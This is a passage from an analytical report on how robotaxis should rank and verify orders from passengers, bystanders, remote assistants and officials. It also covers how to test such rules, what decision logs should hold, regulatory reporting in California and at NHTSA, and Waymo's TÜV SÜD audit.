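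Both halves of the rule are wrong on a rail crossing. Suppose traffic has stopped a robotaxi on the tracks, and the lane ahead has just cleared. The passenger panics and shouts "stop", while a man on the pavement shouts "go". Her command sounds protective and his sounds like an order that requires authority, but staying would keep her in the path of a train and moving would save her life. The car should go, then stop for her on the far side. If it has to travel 15 metres to clear the tracks and accelerates at a gentle 1.5 metres per second squared, it needs about four and a half seconds. It would be better still for the car not to enter a crossing until there is room for it beyond the tracks.

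The rule also endangers a passenger under attack. If the car obeyed every stranger's order to stop, an attacker who had been blocking the road could walk to the passenger's window and hold up a hand, and the car would stay there even though the road ahead was clear. It would refuse the passenger's plea to drive away because the rule requires authority for an order to move.

The rule fails here because it treats an order to stay put like an order to stop. A better rule would let anyone ask a car to reduce danger, let the ADS choose how, and let only people with the right authority hold the car afterwards. An attacker could still make the car pause, but the car could leave as soon as it had a clear path.

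A report from someone with no authority over the car can still be a reason for it to stay still and keep checking. A firefighter has clear authority to keep a car stopped beside a hose, but a passer-by may be the only person who knows that a toddler has crawled under the car. If the ADS cannot rule this out, it should stay still, and staff should check with the passer-by through the car's speaker.

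### A specimen set of rules

A workable scheme ranks kinds of order first and people second, and applies the repaired filter to the result. The following order suits most robotaxis:

1. Avoid an immediate danger to life.
2. Follow an emergency official's directions about traffic, including holds and closures.
3. Carry out a request to stop.
4. Take a path that remote staff have approved.
5. Continue to the passenger's destination.

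If an officer waves the car through a junction just as a passenger asks to stop, the car clears the junction and then pulls over. Two officials rank equally as sources of command, so if they disagree, the car normally stays still while staff find out who is in charge.

The table states this as rules that engineers can implement and staff can learn. The times are examples that a company should adjust after testing.

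| Issuer | Instruction | Proof of identity | Limits | Veto | Time limit | Handover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone outside | Slow or stop | None | Cannot hold the car | ADS chooses a safer place or speed | Until the danger has gone; staff check after 60 seconds | ADS resumes the trip |
| Any passenger | Pull over | Presence in the car | ADS chooses the place | Delay only to avoid immediate physical harm | Until the car stops or the same passenger cancels | Passenger restarts or ends the trip |
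| Passenger who booked | Change the destination | Booking account | Service area and open roads | Refuse places the car may not go | Until the next change or the end of the trip | ADS plans the new route |
| Remote assistant | Answer a question | Hardware login and certificate for that type of question | One object or place; two assistants for school buses, red lights and rail crossings | Discard an answer that sensors contradict | 2 seconds for a traffic light; 60 for a fixed object | ADS keeps driving throughout |
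| Remote assistant | Approve or propose a path | As above | One manoeuvre; no path past an official's hold | Refuse or delay if unsafe | 20 seconds | ADS sends a new request if time runs out |
| Remote assistant | Stop the car | As above | Cannot detain passengers | Delay only to avoid immediate physical harm | Until staff release it | Staff confirm that the scene is clear |
| Field worker | Move the car by hand | Worker's credentials, checked at the car | Walking pace; no paying passenger; live cameras | Brake for a person or obstacle | 5 minutes | ADS and worker both confirm the change |
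| Official at the scene | Stop, stay or move | Uniform with a patrol car, cones or similar; staff check if in doubt | Traffic and safety at the scene | Delay or depart only as far as danger requires | Until an official releases the car or staff confirm they have left | Official releases the car; staff log it |
| Emergency agency | Close an area | Signed message | The area named | Cars inside leave by the safest route | Set by the agency | Agency reopens the area |

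Orders that would do more harm if faked require stricter proof of identity. Anyone can make the car slow down without proving who they are. Waymo and Tesla already require hardware-based multi-factor login for remote staff, according to their letters to Markey, so a stolen password alone would not be enough to log in.

Some data links may be too slow for the two-second limit for traffic lights, in which case the company should not let the car act on remote answers about lights. Holds have no timer, so they last until a person lifts them.

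The handover column prevents two common mistakes. A remote assistant may think that approving a path also ends an officer's hold, and a field worker may walk away before the ADS has resumed driving. A company should test the exact message each person receives, since "vehicle released" could mean either that the car may move or that it is already moving.

Such a table will miss some cases. In those cases, the car should by default finish any manoeuvre that would be unsafe to abandon, move to the least risky place it can reach, and call staff. Staff should not be able to add a new power during the call. If they often need a power that the table lacks, the company can test it and then add a row for it.

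### Go, yes and stop

Suppose a fallen branch blocks a robotaxi's lane. The ADS requests approval to go round it through the oncoming lane. The passenger is late for a train and says "go". Four seconds later, a remote assistant approves the request. Two seconds after that, before the car has moved, a police officer beyond the branch raises a hand.

All three schemes keep the car still. In one, the officer ranks highest; in another, an official's direction outranks an approved path; and in the third, staying put is both safe and lawful. Ranking by kind also shows why the three people barely disagree. The passenger wants to reach the station and has given no new information about the road. The assistant has judged that the car can get round the branch, which may still be true. The officer has forbidden the car to go, perhaps for a reason that the other two can't see.

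The car should tell the passenger that an officer has stopped it, and send the assistant the same message. When the officer waves it on fifty seconds later, the assistant's approval has already expired, so the ADS checks the road and sends a new request. The new request may irritate the passenger, but the branch could have brought down a power cable that was outside the assistant's first view.

Now suppose it is midnight, and the person with the raised hand wears a reflective jacket but has no patrol car, cones or visible badge. If the company ranks people, the outcome depends on how the ADS classifies him. As an officer he could hold the car for an hour, but as a bystander he would rank below the assistant, whose approved path goes past him. Under the specimen rules, the car stops for him because it would stop for anyone. Staff speak to him through the car and call the local police dispatcher.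 If he is an officer, the car stays stopped. If he isn't, the car can leave when it has a clear path, but staff should first ask why he stopped it, because he may be a neighbour who has seen the cable. If he starts pulling at the doors, the car should leave by any clear route without waiting for the dispatcher.

In another version, the officer is genuine, but a parked van beside the robotaxi catches fire. Staying put is no longer safe, so the original filter deletes the officer's order. The car then follows the next-ranked request, the assistant's path, round the branch and past the officer. Firefighters may be running into that street, or the cable may be lying across it.

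The repaired filter keeps the path past the officer in *F*. If the road behind is clear, the car reverses 30 metres and stops, which moves it away from the fire and still serves the purpose of the officer's signal. If another car blocks the way back, the robotaxi edges round the branch and stops short of the officer. This resembles the rule for pilots after Überlingen, who must depart from an instruction no more than necessary, report the departure, and return to the instruction when the danger has passed. Staff tell the officer what the car is doing, and the passenger can get out whenever it is stopped.

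## Testing the rules and recording who ordered what

A company can test each row of the specimen table by writing down the expected result, giving the car an order, and comparing what the car does with that result. The expected result has to be written first because an engineer who has just watched a car hesitate at a junction can usually find a reason to justify it.

### Building the test set

The simplest way to build a test set is to combine every issuer with every instruction, road situation and data link state. Suppose there are eight issuers (the seven in the specimen table and an impostor dressed as a police officer), ten instructions, 20 road situations and four link states (normal, slow, lost halfway through and absent). That gives 8 × 10 × 20 × 4 = 6,400 cases, which would take 533 hours on a closed course at five minutes each.

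Each order can also be right or wrong, which doubles the total to 12,800. Wrong orders from authorised people need testing because the wrong answer in Austin came from an assistant whose job was to answer. Testing only whether the car rejects people without authority, or assuming that authorised people are always right, could not have exposed the problem.

Conflicting orders create many more cases. Eight issuers and ten instructions make 80 possible orders, so one order can follow a different one in 80 × 79 = 6,320 ways. Across all the road situations and link states, that makes 505,600 cases. A simulator could run them, but someone would still have to decide the right result for each.

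Software testers often cover every pair of values at least once instead of every combination. For the original four lists, that takes about 200 cases. These cases would catch a car that ignores police officers at rail crossings, because that fault depends on only two values. They could easily miss a fault that appears only when a remote assistant, a factual answer and a school bus occur together.

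A sensible compromise is to cover pairs for most situations and cross everything where a mistake could kill. For school buses, red lights, rail crossings and people close to the car, crossing everything takes 4 × 8 × 10 × 4 × 2 = 2,560 cases. Some of them might look like this:

| Issuer | Order | Situation | Link | Right result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified assistant | A false "No" about a school bus | Children boarding | Normal | Stay stopped and get a second answer |
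| Certified assistant | "The light is green", true when sent | The light has turned red | Slow | Discard the answer |
| Police officer | "Move forward" | A cyclist is crossing | Normal | Wait for the cyclist, then go |
| Impostor | "Turn into that alley" | Passenger aboard, no patrol car | Absent | Do not enter the alley |
| Guest passenger | "Pull over" | The car is on a rail crossing | Absent | Clear the tracks, then stop |
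| Passer-by | "Stay there, a child is under the car" | Sensors cannot see under the car | Lost halfway | Stay still |

Real incidents supply test cases that nobody thought of. May Mobility told Markey that when its staff could have handled a session better, it builds a simulation of the event to train them. It could run the same simulation on the ADS, including the staff's poor answer, to test whether the vehicle would catch the mistake. The company should also withhold some cases from the engineers who tune the software, who might otherwise fix only those cases and leave the underlying fault.

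### Two error rates

Two rates describe how well the rules work:

- **Harmful orders obeyed**, as a share of all harmful orders. A harmful order is one that the car should not carry out because it is dangerous, rests on a false fact or comes from somebody without the authority to give it.
- **Proper orders refused**, as a share of all proper orders. A delay longer than the rules allow counts as a refusal.

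A company that publishes only one of the two rates tells the public very little, because a car can score perfectly on the first by refusing every command, or on the second by obeying every command.

In this made-up example, a fleet receives 100,000 orders in a month, 100 of them harmful, and the company compares two settings of the veto.

| | Looser veto | Stricter veto |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful orders obeyed | 20 of 100 (20%) | 5 of 100 (5%) |
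| Proper orders refused | 999 of 99,900 (1%) | 5,994 of 99,900 (6%) |

The stricter veto stops 15 more harmful orders but refuses 4,995 more proper ones, or 333 for each harmful order it stops. If each refusal causes a two-minute delay, stopping one harmful order adds about 11 hours of delay. That is worth accepting if the order would have sent a car past children boarding a bus, but not if it would only have scraped a wheel on the kerb. If the refused orders include requests to stop, the stricter setting may also cause injuries. The company should therefore set the veto separately for each kind of order, and report the two rates separately too.

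The mix of cases in a test can hide this drawback. In a test with 500 harmful orders and 500 proper ones, the looser veto would make 105 mistakes and the stricter one 55, so the stricter one would look almost twice as good. On the road, where harmful orders are rare, the stricter veto would make 5,999 mistakes a month and the looser one 1,019.

Because a stricter veto does little about false answers, the company should count those separately.

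### How many trials are enough

Suppose a car gets through 3,000 trials without a failure. Its true failure rate, *p*, may still be above zero. If the trials are independent, the chance of a clean run is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the result leaves reasonably plausible:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/3,000 = 1 in 1,000

By the statistical rule of three, *n* independent trials with no failures give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Supporting a rate below 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 trials without a failure.

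One failure in the 3,000 trials raises the upper limit on the failure rate to about 1 in 630. If engineers fix the fault and rerun the same cases, a clean result shows that they fixed those cases, but it doesn't count as 3,000 new trials. The limit applies only to the mix of orders tested. If the trials cover ten kinds of order equally, each kind has had 300 trials, which even with no failures would only support a failure rate below 1 in 100.

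Even many miles of road testing can give little evidence of whether a vehicle will obey a police officer. California DMV's *Order to Adopt* requires the maker of a heavy truck to complete 250,000 autonomous miles with a test driver aboard before testing without one. If a truck met an officer directing traffic once every 5,000 miles, that distance would include only 50 encounters. Even if the truck obeyed every time, the results would support only the claim that its failure rate is below about 6%.

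Trials that share a cause are not independent. Waymo told California's utilities regulator that 829 of its vehicles spent time in the area affected by San Francisco's power cut in December 2025. Those cars met the same dark traffic lights and depended on the same remote staff, so they did not provide 829 separate tests. If 3,000 trials came in groups of 50 that always succeeded or failed together, they would count as only 60 independent trials, and having no failures would support a failure rate below 1 in 20.

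### Staged trials and real streets

The rule of three also applies only if the trials resemble real driving. California requires companies to test under controlled conditions that simulate the intended operating conditions "as closely as practicable" before they use public roads. On a closed course, however, the actor playing the officer usually signals clearly, there is no real emergency, and the remote assistant may know it is a test.

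CleanTechnica's *Waymo Leads the Way Again with 1st First Responder Program* (2024) quoted Waymo as saying that closed-course tests had confirmed its cars could recognise officers' instructions. This is consistent with Waymo's November 2026 recall over police hand signals, because Waymo had changed its software in the meantime, and an officer on a closed course probably stands in plain view, unlike the officer in the collision that led to the recall.

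Software fixes need checking on the road for the same reason, as the violations after Waymo's school bus update showed.

A company can make its trials more realistic without putting anyone at risk. It can insert recorded scenes into remote assistants' normal work without telling them which are tests or connecting their answers to a car. It can also run a stricter veto silently on cars in service, recording what it would have blocked while the existing veto remains in effect. Neither method shows what would have happened if the car had acted differently, so closed-course and simulator tests are still necessary.

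### What a log must hold

After a disputed event, an investigator needs to work out whether the fault lay with the question, the person, the data link or the car. For an exchange with a remote assistant, the log should hold:

- **The question**, exactly as worded, with the answers that the screen offered.
- **What the person saw**, including the images, any map and the time the car captured each image.
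- **The answer**, with the identity of the person who gave it and the certificate they held.
- **The delay**, with separate times for sending, reading, answering and receiving.
- **The car's decision**, including anything it rejected or postponed.
- **The reason**, meaning the rule that applied, the software version, and the car's estimates before and after the answer.

The car and the operations centre need synchronised clocks, because an error of one second could make an answer from the centre seem to arrive before a light changed when it arrived after. The log should record the reason for each decision as the values the software used at the time, because an explanation that a language model writes afterwards may sound convincing without matching what caused the decision.

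The same list works for other orders with small changes. For an officer's gesture, the log should include the video and the ADS's classification of the person and the signal. For a spoken order, it should include the audio, the words the software recognised and the request it passed on. Cabin recordings are more intrusive, so the company should delete them within days unless somebody reports a problem.

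All seven companies told Markey that they log remote sessions or staff inputs, but the detail varies. Interiano wrote that Aurora starts recording as soon as a specialist opens the remote assistance tool, and links the recording to that person. May Mobility adds every staff proposal to the vehicle's log and records staff screens throughout each shift, though it does not keep the raw data it streamed to staff. Tesla logs all remote actions and audits selected sessions every week.

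Waymo and Motional evidently also record how long staff take to answer, because both use that time to measure performance. This could encourage staff to rush, so the companies should check whether the fastest answers are wrong more often.

None of the letters mentions recording why the ADS accepted or rejected what a person told it. The companies may well record this, but a regulator should ask, because a wrong answer from staff needs a different remedy from a poor decision by the ADS to rely on it. The regulator should also ask how long the companies keep their records, because a school district may not complain until weeks after an event. May Mobility and Motional mention retention periods but don't give their length.

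### What regulators receive

In California's new monthly reports on immobilised driverless test cars, a company must state whether the ADS or remote assistance tried to move the car, and who or what finally moved it. It must also report whether the car was on rail tracks, and whether another of its cars was stuck within 50 metres. These details could reveal a fleet-wide failure, but they don't include the car's question to remote assistance, the answer or the reason. If a car waits ten minutes for an answer and then drives off by itself, the company does not have to report the delay.

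The state's safety-case requirements cover more of the exchange, but only in general terms. A company has to describe what triggers remote assistance, the response times, the data that assistants receive, and how it tested the system against its average and longest delays. The California DMV therefore doesn't learn what an assistant actually saw on a particular occasion.

California also requires the car to have a separate recorder that stores at least 30 seconds of sensor data from before a collision, and the company must preserve the data for three years. Thirty seconds may be too short to include the start of a remote exchange, and the requirement doesn't cover orders given after the impact, such as the remote assistant's direction to move to the kerb in Santa Monica.

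The federal reporting rule also applies only after a crash. Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a company must report within five days if its automated driving system was engaged within 30 seconds of a crash that killed someone, sent someone to hospital, struck a pedestrian or cyclist, set off an air bag or led to a tow. Companies report less serious crashes monthly. An incident counts as a crash only if a physical impact causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death.

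The order worked quickly in Santa Monica. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) records that Waymo reported the crash the day it happened, and that the report prompted an investigation five days later. The order did not require a report of the Austin error because there was no impact. The public knows about that error partly because the bus had cameras to catch passing vehicles and the school district had been reporting such incidents, according to the NTSB.

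Companies may also ask NHTSA to keep the written account of a crash confidential. Redacting it would have completely hidden the remote operator's role in two of Tesla's five crashes under remote control. Waymo and Zoox say they do not make such requests.

A better rule would require a report whenever a remote operator's answer leads to a serious traffic violation or a car disobeys an emergency official, even if there is no collision. Companies may object to reporting many harmless events. A short form with the six items from the log would limit the work, and companies could report minor cases as monthly totals.

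### The TÜV SÜD audit

The most substantial outside check on remote assistance so far is an audit that Waymo commissioned from TÜV SÜD. Waymo (2025) announced in November that the auditors had spent several months on its remote assistance and safety-case programmes. For remote assistance, they examined training and daily practice, visited a site for several days, and confirmed that Waymo's policies and practices followed the AVSC best practice. Waymo told Markey in a letter that the audit also covered cybersecurity.

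The audit is useful evidence that Waymo trains its staff and follows its own procedures, which outsiders could not otherwise check. But Waymo's accounts of the audit report no rate of wrong answers and no test in which the auditors fed the ADS a false answer. Waymo's claim that the audit verifies "over a decade of engineering rigor and operational excellence" goes well beyond what those accounts describe.

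The wrong answer in Austin came about two months after the announcement. Following the best practice was not enough to prevent a dangerous answer from reaching a car and changing what it did. The audit may still have been careful, since even a well-run programme will make some mistakes.

Watching people work is also a poor way to find rare errors. If one answer in 10,000 is wrong, an auditor who watches 1,000 answers has about a 90% chance of seeing no mistakes.

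The auditor could check results as well as process. It could randomly select 3,000 past questions where a mistake might kill someone, and have two reviewers answer each one without seeing the original reply. At two minutes a question, this would take each reviewer 100 hours. The auditor could then replay the same scenes in a simulator with the answers reversed, and count how often the car drives on.
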